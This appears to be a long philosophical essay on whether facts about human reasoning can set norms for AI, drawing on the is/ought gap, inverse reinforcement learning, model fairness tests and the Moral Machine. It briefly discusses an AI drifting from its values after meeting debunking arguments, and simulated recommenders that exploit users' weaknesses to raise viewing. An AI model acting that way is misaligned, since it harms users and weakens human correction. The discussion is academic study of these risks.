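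Bhargava and colleagues asked six models, all released in 2025 or 2026, which candidate was likely to get the better outcome and which one should. Another model sorted the answers into those that favoured A, those that favoured B, and those that treated the two equally or declined to choose. A human checker agreed with 98.8% of a sample of 720 verdicts. The main score is

separation = share of equal answers to "should" − share of equal answers to "likely"

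In criminal justice, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the candidates equally in 100% of its decisions and 5% of its predictions, for a separation of +0.95. GPT-5.5 treated them equally in all of its decisions and predictions, for a separation of 0.

In hiring, housing and a few education cases, the "should" question also ordered the model to select one candidate, which discouraged equal answers. Bhargava and colleagues therefore ran those cases again without the order. The averages over the six subjects were:

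| Model | Separation | Without the order to select one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.52 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.42 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.5's negative score comes mostly from the instruction to choose. In hiring, it predicted equal treatment in all 150 scenarios, then picked someone in 66 when required to.

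A high separation doesn't mean a model predicts well, because the score isn't based on comparing its predictions with real decisions. If employers chose candidate A 52% of the time, "about equally likely" would be a better forecast than a confident "A", but it would lower the model's score. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that declining to predict can be reasonable caution.

Bhargava and colleagues also acknowledge that people disagree about whether equal treatment is the right target. It fits American law against treating people differently because of race or sex, and nothing else in the scenarios distinguishes the candidates. But supporters of affirmative action might favour B when qualifications are equal, as might followers of John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst off. Their claim that the separation score is meaningful under either theory is doubtful. A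 model that always predicted A and always recommended B would distinguish perfectly between the two questions, but it would never give an equal answer to either, so its separation score would be 0 − 0 = 0.

The order of the candidates mattered a great deal when models had to choose. The main tests always listed A first. On a scale from +1 (always favouring A) to −1 (always favouring B), leaving out equal answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 in hiring decisions. With B listed first, it scored −0.91. The average of the two scores is about −0.11, a slight lean towards B. Half the difference between them, about 0.80, measures the preference for whoever comes first. All six models had this preference in hiring, and all six leaned towards B once Bhargava and colleagues averaged over both orders. A model has no reason to favour the first name on a list, whether its job is to predict or to decide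 fairly.

The wording of the question mattered too. In a simplified version of the test, removing the word "likely" cut GPT-OSS 120B's separation from 0.51 to 0.06, although the question still began with "In the real world". Users don't always state which job they want done, and a standard that depends on the job is of little use when the machine can't identify it.

### Jobs that nobody should do

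A machine can also do a harmful job well. Gulati and colleagues point out that casinos, addictive apps and political campaigns on social media already exploit people's biases. A program for keeping gamblers at the table would probably do better if it could predict and encourage the gambler's fallacy, so by the standard of its job it should do both.

Defenders can reply that a standard for doing a job well isn't meant to show that the job is worth doing. Locksmiths and burglars, for example, may agree about what makes a good lockpick. This is a fair reply, but it leaves us needing some other basis for deciding whether anyone should build the casino program. Appealing to a wider job, such as serving the public, doesn't provide one, because someone still has to say what serves the public and why that matters more than the casino's profits. Defenders of the fourth view therefore have to draw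 on people's considered judgement, or on moral principles that don't depend on that judgement. They can't draw on the third view, since it also takes the goal as given.

The jobs of predicting and deciding can also overlap. A recruiter might ask a model which of two equally qualified candidates is likely to be chosen, and then interview only that one. The prediction may be accurate, but the recruiter has used it to make the decision it predicted. If the designers know that recruiters use the answers this way, they can't defend the system by saying its job was only to predict.

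## Whether facts about reasoning can support a rule for reasoning

If psychologists find that most people solve a problem in a certain way, that doesn't settle whether a machine should solve it that way too. Similarly, an accurate forecast of unfair hiring decisions doesn't make those decisions fair.

David Hume raised the general problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality would describe God or human affairs and then start telling readers what they ought to do, without explaining the change. He asked for an explanation of "what seems altogether inconceivable", how a claim containing "ought" could follow from claims of an entirely different kind. On the standard reading, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume (1711—1776)*, he meant that nobody can simply deduce an obligation from facts. Some scholars think he meant only that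 the step is difficult. Quintelier and Fessler (2011) point out in *Naturalizing the normative and the bridges between “is” and “ought”* that he was arguing that people discover vice and virtue by sentiment and not merely by reason or observation.

Hume's point is easy to confuse with what G. E. Moore called the naturalistic fallacy in *Principia Ethica* (1903), but Moore was attacking definitions. He argued that if "good" meant "pleasant", it would be pointless to ask whether something pleasant is good, yet people can sensibly ask that. He concluded that "good" has no definition in natural terms. His test also applies to reasoning, since someone can know that most people follow a rule and still sensibly ask whether it is a good one. But the test shows less than Moore hoped, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is.

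### The missing premise

The simplest argument from human reasoning to machine reasoning goes like this:

1. Most people reason in way W.
2. Therefore, machines should reason in way W.

The first line could be true and the second false, so the argument is invalid. Adding a premise repairs it:

1. Most people reason in way W.
2. If most people reason in way W, machines should reason in way W.
3. Therefore, machines should reason in way W.

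The new second line is a bridge premise, and the argument is now only as good as that premise. Quintelier and Zijlstra (2014) use this form in *How (not) to argue about is/ought inferences in the cognitive sciences* to distinguish Hume's objection from Moore's. Hume objects that the argument is invalid without a bridge premise, while Moore accepts that adding one makes it valid but objects that no bridge premise is true. This reading credits Moore with too much, because his test counts only against premises that are supposed to be true by definition. "Machines should not deceive patients" is not a definition, so it may be true despite his test.

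This particular bridge premise is hard to believe. If most doctors neglect base rates, it requires a medical AI to neglect them too.

One alternative is to take only the most intelligent people as the model, as Keith Stanovich once did. Mike Oaksford and J. Sellen answered him in 2000 with a different experiment, in which people who scored high on schizotypy, a personality trait that involves odd beliefs and perceptions, were more likely to reason logically. By the same kind of inference, people ought not to reason logically in that task. Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion, presumably because people already think, independently of the experiments, that intelligence is a good sign in a reasoner and schizotypy is not.

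The other replacements also depend on a norm. A machine could copy the rules that people accept in reflective equilibrium, or it could copy people's habits because its job is to predict people. Either may be a good idea, but more facts about people can't establish that without another bridge premise. At some point the defender has to accept a normative claim on other grounds.

Quintelier and Zijlstra think that critics who cite Hume are too strict with psychologists, who rarely claim to deduce anything. They read the psychologists' arguments as defeasible, meaning that the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. "This flower looks red, so it is red" is a good argument of this kind until someone mentions the red lamp above the flower. This reading is fair, but a defeasible argument still needs some reason to think that its premises support its conclusion. People trust the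 look of a flower because they have checked many such judgements, for example by taking things out into daylight. A researcher who wanted to run a similar check on whether intelligent people tend to use the right rules would already need to know which rules are right.

### Prior's dilemma

So far the gap looks like elementary logic. In 1960 the New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior showed that it is surprisingly hard to state. He started with this argument:

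1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

It is valid, because "either P or Q" is true whenever P is. If the conclusion counts as normative, Prior has derived an "ought" from a fact. If it counts as factual, he can use it as a premise:

1. Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
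2. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
3. Therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid too, and its conclusion is certainly normative. So an "ought" seems to follow from facts however one classifies the sentence with "or".

Prior's examples refute the simplest version of Hume's claim. Charles Pigden repairs it by asking whether an argument's validity depends on the "ought" in its conclusion. In the first argument it does not, because the argument stays valid if "ought to be shot" in the conclusion is replaced with "are hedgehogs". In the second it does, but the premises already contain an "ought". Pigden's rule is that an argument's validity can depend on an "ought" in the conclusion only if there is also one in the premises. The same holds for "hedgehogs", so on his account the gap is a general feature of logic and is not specific to morality.

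Gerhard Schurz proved a similar result in 1997 for a large family of formal logics. If a conclusion follows from purely factual premises, one can replace whatever it says ought to happen with anything else, and the argument remains valid. For example, if tea is popular, it follows that either tea is popular or all New Zealanders ought to be given some, and the argument would be just as valid if the conclusion said they ought to be given something else. Schurz's result holds only for logics that have no bridge premise among their axioms, so it leaves open whether some bridge premise is true.

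Gillian Russell, working partly with Greg Restall, took another approach. On this account, a sentence is descriptive if changing the norms but not the facts never affects whether it is true. It is normative if, whenever it is true, some change in the norms would make it false. Prior's sentence with "or" is neither. While tea-drinking is common, no change in the norms can make the sentence false, but if the English gave up tea, its truth would depend entirely on the norms. So neither of Prior's arguments goes from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion.

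No valid argument derives a normative conclusion from descriptive premises alone. Suppose one did. Its conclusion would have to be true whenever its premises were. But if the norms were different, the conclusion could be false while the premises, being descriptive, stayed true. So the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

Many rules for reasoning fall outside these definitions. One example is "if the disease is rare, the system ought to lower its estimate". On the usual logical reading of "if", this sentence is automatically true when the disease is common. No change in the norms can then make it false, so it doesn't count as normative. Schurz's result covers mixed sentences like this one, so the two approaches complement each other.

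Another of Prior's examples applies to the view that a machine's standard comes from its job. If someone is a sea captain, it follows that they ought to do whatever a sea captain ought to do. Likewise, a medical AI ought to do whatever a medical AI ought to do, but this inference doesn't specify what that is, so it doesn't help anyone build one.

### Searle's promise

John Searle thought he could cross the gap without tricks. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964) he argued in five steps:

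1. Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

Searle added conditions to rule out cases where, for example, Jones is an actor on a stage or something more important prevents him from paying. The disputed step is from "Jones promised" to "Jones undertook an obligation". Searle thought that whoever promises undertakes an obligation by definition.

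Under some codes of honour, an insulted man has an obligation to fight a duel. An anthropologist can report this obligation without thinking that anyone ought to fight. If Jones's obligation is of this kind, the argument shows only that he ought to pay according to the rules of promising. The conclusion that he really ought to pay also requires the premise that people ought to follow those rules. Almost everyone accepts that premise, which may be why it is easy to overlook.

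Searle restricted his argument to activities that exist only because of their rules, such as chess. A player who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess, whereas someone who eats with their fingers is still eating. Elqayam and Evans draw a similar contrast in language between "Kicked Jack ball the", which is not a sentence, and "I don't know nothing", which is a sentence that purists dislike.

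The doctors who answered 95% broke the rules of probability, but they were still reasoning, though badly. In this respect the rules of probability differ from those of chess, since someone who breaks the rules of chess is not playing chess at all. An AI that labels a number "probability" comes closer to Searle's case, because users will rely on the label much as Smith relies on Jones. Its developers then ought to make sure that the number behaves like a probability, but only because they ought not to mislead people.

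### What an engineer's specification settles

Elqayam and Evans distinguish three uses of "ought" and related words. "Poverty should not exist" is an evaluation. "You must take the second exit from the roundabout" is an instruction for reaching a destination. "Ron should be able to catch the 4:25 to Birmingham" is only a prediction. They object when psychologists treat logic or probability theory as an evaluative "ought" that applies to people whatever their goals, but they do not object to the instrumental "ought" used in giving directions.

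An engineer's specification gives instrumental "oughts". Suppose a hospital specifies that its diagnostic system must flag at least 990 out of every 1,000 patients who have a disease. In trials, flagging everyone with an estimated risk above 1% catches 995 out of 1,000, while a threshold of 5% catches only 940. The engineers ought to choose the 1% threshold over the 5% one. This conclusion follows from the specification and the trial results alone, so anyone who disagrees with it is making a mistake about facts.

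The specification includes no reason for setting the target at 99. As Schurz explained in his reply to Elqayam and Evans, a norm about means has whatever value its end has. The norm "Reduce carbon dioxide emissions" is instrumental, but it matters a great deal because of what the emissions do. Likewise, the 1% threshold is only as well justified as the hospital's reason for choosing 99.

Elqayam and Evans admit that the boundary between the two kinds is hard to draw formally. Samuels and Fuller (2011), in *Overselling the case against normativism*, broadly agree with them but think that they define a rational norm too narrowly and so refute only one restrictive version of the view they attack. Jonathan Weinberg notes that Elqayam and Evans readily talk of "well-calibrated beliefs", which is already a term of praise. Elqayam and Evans also make an exception for applied work. Someone who wants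 to improve thinking needs a way to tell good thinking from bad. Building a medical AI is applied work of this kind, so its developers can't follow Elqayam and Evans's advice to psychologists to stop asking how people ought to reason.

### Rival standards for the same four cards

Elqayam and Evans give this advice partly because psychologists seldom agree on a standard for reasoning. In a memory experiment, a participant who claims to recognize a word they were not shown earlier has made an error, whatever theory one holds. In reasoning experiments, however, several formal systems often fit the same task, and Elqayam and Evans say that rival systems tend to multiply the longer researchers study it.

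The main example is Wason's selection task, in which people see four cards showing A, G, 3 and 7 and choose which to turn over to test the rule that an A must have a 3 on the other side. Few people choose A and 7, the cards that classical logic requires, and many choose A and 3 instead. Turning over the 3 looks pointless, because nothing on its other side could break the rule.

Oaksford and Nick Chater explained this choice by treating the cards as a sample from a larger pack. In a simplified version of their model, the participant starts out thinking it equally likely that the rule holds and that letters and numbers are unrelated. With p as the probability that the rule holds, the participant's uncertainty is

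H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when the participant is certain. The value of turning a card is the amount by which it reduces this uncertainty on average.

Suppose that 10% of cards in the pack have an A and 20% have a 3. If the rule holds, the A card certainly has a 3 on the back. If letters and numbers are unrelated, it has a 3 only 20% of the time. Finding a 3 therefore raises the probability of the rule from 50% to 83%, and finding anything else reduces it to zero. On average, turning the A removes 0.61 bits of uncertainty. The same calculation for all four cards, and for a pack in which As and 3s are common, gives:

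| Card turned | Bits gained if 10% have an A and 20% a 3 | Bits gained if 50% have an A and 80% a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| G | 0.01 | 0.03 |

When As and 3s are rare, the two best cards are the ones that many people choose. When they are common, the 7 is the best card and the 3 is nearly useless. So information theory supports the popular answer only if we assume that As and 3s are rare and treat the question as one about a pack. In a commentary on Elqayam and Evans's article, Emmanuel Pothos and Jerome Busemeyer replied that the task is a deductive problem with a correct answer, however well information theory explains what people do. Other researchers have analysed the task with decision theory, or with logics that allow for exceptions.

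More experiments won't settle which of these standards is right, because people who disagree about the standard can still accept the same data. In the results, most people meet the standard of information theory but fail that of classical logic.

Elqayam and Evans think researchers miss this because they confuse a theory of what people's rules are with a theory of what the rules should be. Linguists distinguish the two. "I don't know nothing" follows the grammar of African American Vernacular English, and a linguist can describe that grammar without recommending or condemning it.

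They accuse Oaksford and Chater of exactly this confusion, and set out their argument as follows:

1. People behave in a way that approximates Bayesian probability.
2. This behaviour is successful.
3. Therefore, Bayesian probability is the right standard.

Oaksford and Chater (2011), in *The “is-ought fallacy” fallacy*, agree that this argument would be hopeless and deny having made it. Their method, which they call rational analysis, is meant to explain what people do. Researchers state a goal, describe the environment, assume a few limits on computation and work out the best behaviour. They then compare it with what people do and revise their assumptions if the two differ. Once the goal and the environment are fixed, the best behaviour is a matter of fact, just as the shortest route through a given set of towns is. When Oaksford and Chater need to defend probability theory as a norm, they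 appeal to Dutch book arguments, not experiments.

The reply successfully defends the method, but perhaps not everything they had written about it. In one earlier book that Elqayam and Evans quote, they say that this level of explanation "must be normatively justified", and in another, also quoted, that standards of rationality develop along with the explanation of the data.

When a prediction from a rational analysis fails, researchers may assume a different goal or environment. This is reasonable because they want to find out what people are trying to do, but it means a developer can't treat the fitted goal as the one a machine should have. Dutch book arguments don't solve this problem, because they require consistent probabilities but don't establish whether to maximize information or whether As are rare. If a machine has to check the rule for just these four cards, it should turn over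 A and 7. If it is sampling from a large database, the table is a better guide, and the machine's developers should find out how common As and 3s are.

### Facts as minor premises

Facts about people can't supply a norm, but they often determine what an existing norm requires. Suppose that a medical AI ought to explain results in a form that patients understand, which is an uncontroversial norm. Since people follow counts better than percentages, the system should say "100 out of 5,095" before it says "2%".

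Facts can also be grounds for rejecting a proposed norm, given the principle that "ought" implies "can". Quintelier and Fessler give the example of a theory that good actions are never motivated by emotion. They cite evidence that people probably can't act morally without some emotional motivation, and philosophers reject the theory on that ground. This use of facts doesn't transfer easily to machines, which may lack emotional motivation or may not need it.

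### Where a judgement comes from

Facts can also show that a judgement has an unreliable source. The psychologist Joshua Greene has used them this way against some common moral intuitions. In his best-known case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people say that pushing him would be wrong. In experiments that Greene and colleagues published in 2009, 31% of participants approved of pushing the man, but 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch. The man dies in both versions, and his body stops the trolley in both. Greene concluded that people respond partly to the use of muscular force. His argument is roughly this:

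1. The judgement that pushing is wrong depends partly on whether the agent uses muscular force.
2. Whether the agent uses muscular force makes no moral difference.
3. Therefore, people should have less confidence in the judgement.

Greene wants to go further. He associates such judgements with quick emotional responses, and judgements in favour of saving the greater number with slower deliberation. In a 2014 article he compares quick responses to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in conditions like those the manufacturer prepared for. He argues that it would be a miracle if quick responses also worked well on problems that neither evolution, nor culture, nor personal experience had prepared people for. He takes this to favour consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results.

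The philosopher Selim Berker had objected to an earlier version of this argument in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). The second premise is a moral claim, which people accept by consulting their moral intuitions, not brain scans. In Berker's view, all of the argument's force comes from this appeal to intuition.

Berker is right that the argument needs a moral premise and that it doesn't need brain scans, since the trapdoor experiment requires only a questionnaire. But the first premise still contributes to the argument. Before the experiments, few people who disapproved of pushing would have guessed that muscular force had much to do with their disapproval. Greene compares this to jury verdicts in death-penalty cases. Everyone agrees that race should not affect those verdicts, but it takes research to find out whether it does.

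The trolley argument is weaker than the one about juries. Its moral premise is more open to dispute, and 37% of participants didn't approve of using the trapdoor, so muscular force can't be the whole explanation. Even if the argument succeeded, it wouldn't establish consequentialism, because losing confidence in one judgement doesn't justify a general theory, and the judgement that five deaths are worse than one also has psychological causes.

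### Debunking arguments and AI

In a debunking argument, the origin of a belief is given as a reason to doubt it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true by luck, but the person no longer has any reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection takes the place of the pill. The premise is that selection shaped people's values and favoured whatever helped people reproduce, whether or not it was morally true.

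Some of these arguments apply only to particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for one's own species. The most ambitious version applies to all human values, and Dale and Saad point out that it would leave developers with nothing to aim for. Telling an AI to follow whatever moral theory is true wouldn't solve the problem, because the decision to give that instruction is also a value judgement. Critics say that such sweeping arguments prove too much, since they would undermine beliefs that nobody should give up.

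Dale and Saad don't claim that the arguments are sound, but an AI might change its values even after encountering a bad one. They doubt that developers could prevent this by hiding the premises, because these are scattered throughout human writing. A system that never encountered such arguments in training could start out with good values and lose them in use. Training an AI to accept the good arguments is also risky, because one that correctly learned to distrust favouritism towards its own group might go on to dismiss the special importance of friends and family. It might also apply the same method to its own values, since they come from people who had various motives for choosing them.

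They therefore recommend that an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, and that people should be able to correct it. Ignoring a sound argument leaves a mistake that people can fix later, whereas accepting an unsound one could make a powerful system dangerous. This seems sensible as long as people can still correct the AI and are willing to. If they trained it to share their blind spots, they would see little reason to correct it.

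As a further safeguard, Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks that can act only when most or all of them agree. They suggest a test in which the members see invented evidence of a suspect evolutionary origin for the belief that early death is bad. The members would then vote on whether to kill someone for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would stop the killing. Dale and Saad admit that the design suits only situations where doing nothing is safe, which rules out driving on a highway. The design also depends on the members making different mistakes. Their simplest example uses three copies of GPT-4, each fine-tuned to a different outlook, and copies of one model could easily accept the same bad argument.

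## Whether a machine can learn what is right from what people do

Writing down everything people care about is hard, so some researchers would rather have machines learn it by watching people. The best-known method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. That works for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but nobody knows what numbers to give a robot for scrambling an egg. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches people who can already do the task and infers the reward function they seem to be maximizing.

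Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. A system that only copied past trips would be less useful on a new road, because it would not have learned what travellers wanted from a route.

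### What behaviour leaves open

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many reward functions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) mentions the extreme case, in which every action earns the same reward and so any behaviour is optimal. Other ambiguities matter only when circumstances change. Suppose someone walks through a park to a café every morning. They may enjoy the park or only want the coffee. Either reward function predicts the walk, but their predictions differ if the café moves.

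Researchers usually allow for some random error in people's choices. In a common model, the odds of choosing action a over action b are

P(a) / P(b) = exp[(Q(a) − Q(b)) / σ]

where Q is the value of an action, including what the person expects to follow from it, and σ is the amount of noise. If someone takes a second biscuit 73% of the time, the odds are 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so taking the biscuit is worth about σ more to them than leaving it. Using a model of this kind, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that watching a person in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover the whole reward function, except for a constant added to every reward.

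Results like this depend on knowing how the person makes choices and what they believe. A doctor might treat everyone who tests positive for the rare disease. The treatment harms any patient by 1 unit, so it is worth giving only if the chance of disease times the benefit of treating it is more than 1. A doctor who believes the chance is 95% will treat if the benefit is above 1.05 units. A machine that assumes the doctor knows the correct figure of 2% will attribute the doctor's error to the doctor's values, and wrongly conclude that the doctor puts the benefit above 50 units.

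In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied such errors mathematically and found that even a slightly wrong assumption about how much a person discounts the future, or about what actions lead to, can make the inferred reward function very wrong. Most methods assume that people discount by the same proportion for each period of delay, despite a lot of evidence that they don't.

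### The second biscuit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a machine can't learn a person's errors and desires together from behaviour alone, because behaviour alone can't separate the two.

Suppose Ann takes a second biscuit whenever someone offers her one. She may like biscuits and be good at getting what she likes. She may dislike biscuits but be so irrational that she always does what she wants least. Or she may not care either way and take the biscuit by reflex.

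Armstrong and Mindermann call a person's behaviour in every possible situation their policy, π. The reward function R represents what the person wants. A planner p is whatever turns wants into behaviour, with all its skill and all its biases, so that p(R) = π. The three accounts of Ann are then:

| Account of Ann | Planner | Reward for taking the biscuit | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes biscuits | Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | Takes it |
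| Perfectly irrational, dislikes biscuits | Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | Takes it |
| Indifferent, acts by reflex | Produces the same behaviour whatever the reward | 0 | Takes it |

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. So every reward function is compatible with everything Ann does. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because π already covers them all. Asking her whether she loves biscuits doesn't help either, because her answer is more behaviour, and the perfectly irrational Ann would give the same answer.

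Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this preference favours the wrong accounts:

1. Any account of Ann, made up of a planner and a reward function, allows a program to work out her policy by applying one to the other. A description of the policy therefore needs to be hardly any longer than the shortest account.
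2. Given the policy, a few more lines of code are enough to write any of the three accounts in the table. For the first, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever Ann does and 0 to everything else.
3. So all three are about as short as an account can be.

A realistic account would be longer. Ann might like biscuits, want to eat fewer and give in when she is tired, and the account would have to include how much tiredness matters. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. An account of a person has to include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, but this depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true account is very short, though they would need to know the true account first.

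Another part of the result doesn't need the conjecture. If we reverse every reward in the realistic account, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given, the account predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer. A machine therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether to give Ann what she wants or the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their theorem an instance of Hume's point that an "ought" doesn't follow from an "is". The comparison is a little loose, because what Ann wants is a fact about Ann. The theorem is about inferring what people want from their behaviour, while Hume's argument is about the next step, from what they want to what ought to happen. A machine that knew for certain that a gambler wanted to keep betting would still not know whether to help. But norms come into the first step too. To decide which of Ann's actions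 are mistakes, someone needs a view of how she ought to reason, and people disagree about that, as they did over Allais's gambles.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies Hume's argument to every method that trains AI on human choices. A person who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. Spizzirri says no amount of further behavioural data can tell these apart. That seems too strong, given some ordinary assumptions about people. If a rater misunderstood the options, for example, explaining them and asking again will often reveal it. But more data won't show whether a machine should act on a particular deep commitment.

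### Assumptions that make the inference possible

People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. A full list of such assumptions would be too long to write by hand.

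The noise model above assumes that σ is positive, which is easy to miss. If σ were −1, someone who disliked the second biscuit by 1 unit would also take it 73% of the time. Researchers rule out a negative σ before they see any data, and hardly anyone would object.

Recent work tries to assume less:

- **A limit on mistakes.** *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires only a stated limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best. If Ann takes the biscuit and never loses more than 0.2 units by a choice, taking it can't be worth less than −0.2 to her. Each further person with the same goals can narrow the range.
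- **Learning over time.** Some people are still finding out how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if all we know is that their average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, we can identify their favourite action in each situation but not how they rank the others. Adding the noise model makes it possible to estimate the rest.
- **A known goal.** Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed each server wanted to win the game. With the reward settled, the researchers could work out what the players believed about where to serve.

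The tennis assumption is safe, but we have no equally safe assumption for most of life. And when an assumption is wrong, the error may not show in the data. Rawat and Rust point out that a model with false rewards can fit observed behaviour perfectly, then predict badly when conditions change.

Gorman and Armstrong simulated what can happen when a machine treats people's weaknesses as things to satisfy. Their recommendation systems chose one of 1,000 videos a day for each user. Some features of a video matched the user's preferences, such as its genre, and others worked on the user's irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watched to the end was

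exp(−d² − e²)

where d is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and e is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Only the preferences affected how much the user benefited, which was 10 − 100d², with 0 standing for whatever else they could have done with the time. A system that knew everything about its users and tried to keep them watching succeeded about 77% of the time, and left them worse off by about 2.4 units. One that always chose the video they would most enjoy succeeded only 46% of the time but left them about 3 units better off. Gorman and Armstrong chose these formulas, so the figures don't measure any real service. They do show how a system could do well on viewing figures, which are a record of what people did, while making its users worse off.

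### Copying conduct or testing it

A machine that learned exactly what people want and why they act would still learn their bad conduct along with the good. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) distinguishes two ways of giving a machine values. Mimetic alignment imitates what people do, say or prefer, while anchored alignment ties the machine's behaviour to values that matter in themselves, such as fairness or health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person. An anchored one would be honest apart from the usual exceptions, such as lying to a gunman who asks where your spouse is.

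Kim and colleagues use Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of mimesis going wrong. Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, some of whom sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it soon sent similar messages itself. A robot wheelchair did better, learning to keep right by watching pedestrians. But those pedestrians were considerate, and Kim and colleagues warn that the same method on a crowded New York street might produce a "demon wheelchair". Somebody has to decide which pedestrians are worth copying, because the wheelchair can't learn that from watching them.

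Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a hybrid in which ethical principles set a test and facts about people determine whether an action passes it. One of these principles is the generalization principle, from Immanuel Kant. An agent acts for reasons, and those reasons would justify the same action for anyone else they apply to. So the agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone with those reasons could act on them while the reasons still held.

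An ambulance's software might turn on the siren whenever this would shorten the trip, even when there is no emergency. The test is whether sirens would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip. A machine can survey drivers about how they would respond, without asking whether the plan is ethical, but it can't answer the question from principles. If most drivers would start to ignore sirens, using them would no longer save time, and the plan fails. A rule of using the siren only in emergencies would presumably pass.

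The principle can forbid harmless acts. Someone might go to the gym at six in the morning because it is empty then. If everyone who wanted an empty gym went at six, it would no longer be empty, so the principle forbids going. A defender could restate the reasons, perhaps as "I go at six unless it gets busy", but then the verdict depends on how someone words the reasons. Most readers will probably reject the first wording because they already know that going to the gym is harmless. Judging the wording this way is the method of reflective equilibrium, and it brings back the moral intuitions that Kim and colleagues wanted machines to do without.

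The choice of principles is also disputed, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they don't defend theirs. They use three: generalization, respect for other people's autonomy, and maximizing utility among the actions that pass the first two. In one of their cases, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. They conclude that the driver must brake, because not braking is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans, whereas a driver who brakes can believe that the car behind might stop in time, even if this is unlikely. They don't use the utility principle to decide this case. A utilitarian would first ask how likely the second crash was and how many people it would injure, so programming either approach into a car means taking a side in the dispute.

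### Asking people for their judgements

A machine could learn from what people say is right instead of copying what they do. This avoids some of the trouble with Tay and the gambler, since people often disapprove of things they themselves do. The Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab, asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. By 2018 it had collected more than 30 million responses from over 180 countries, according to Kim and colleagues.

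Edmond Awad and colleagues published the main results that year in *The Moral Machine experiment*, after collecting about 40 million decisions. The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied between countries, which fell into three broad groups that Awad and colleagues called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern group, which included Japan and China, than in the Southern group, which included much of Latin America. The website's visitors had chosen to take part and were disproportionately young, male and educated, so the national figures do not represent whole countries.

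Other researchers used the responses to build a system that decides by vote, using the Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking. Suppose first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place none. If three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then A gets 6 points and B gets 7. B wins, although a simple majority vote would choose A. The responses can't determine which voting rule to use, and Kim and colleagues add that under any rule it is doubtful that the option with the most points is right. As a counterexample, they cite Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, which voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to take the right to vote away from black men.

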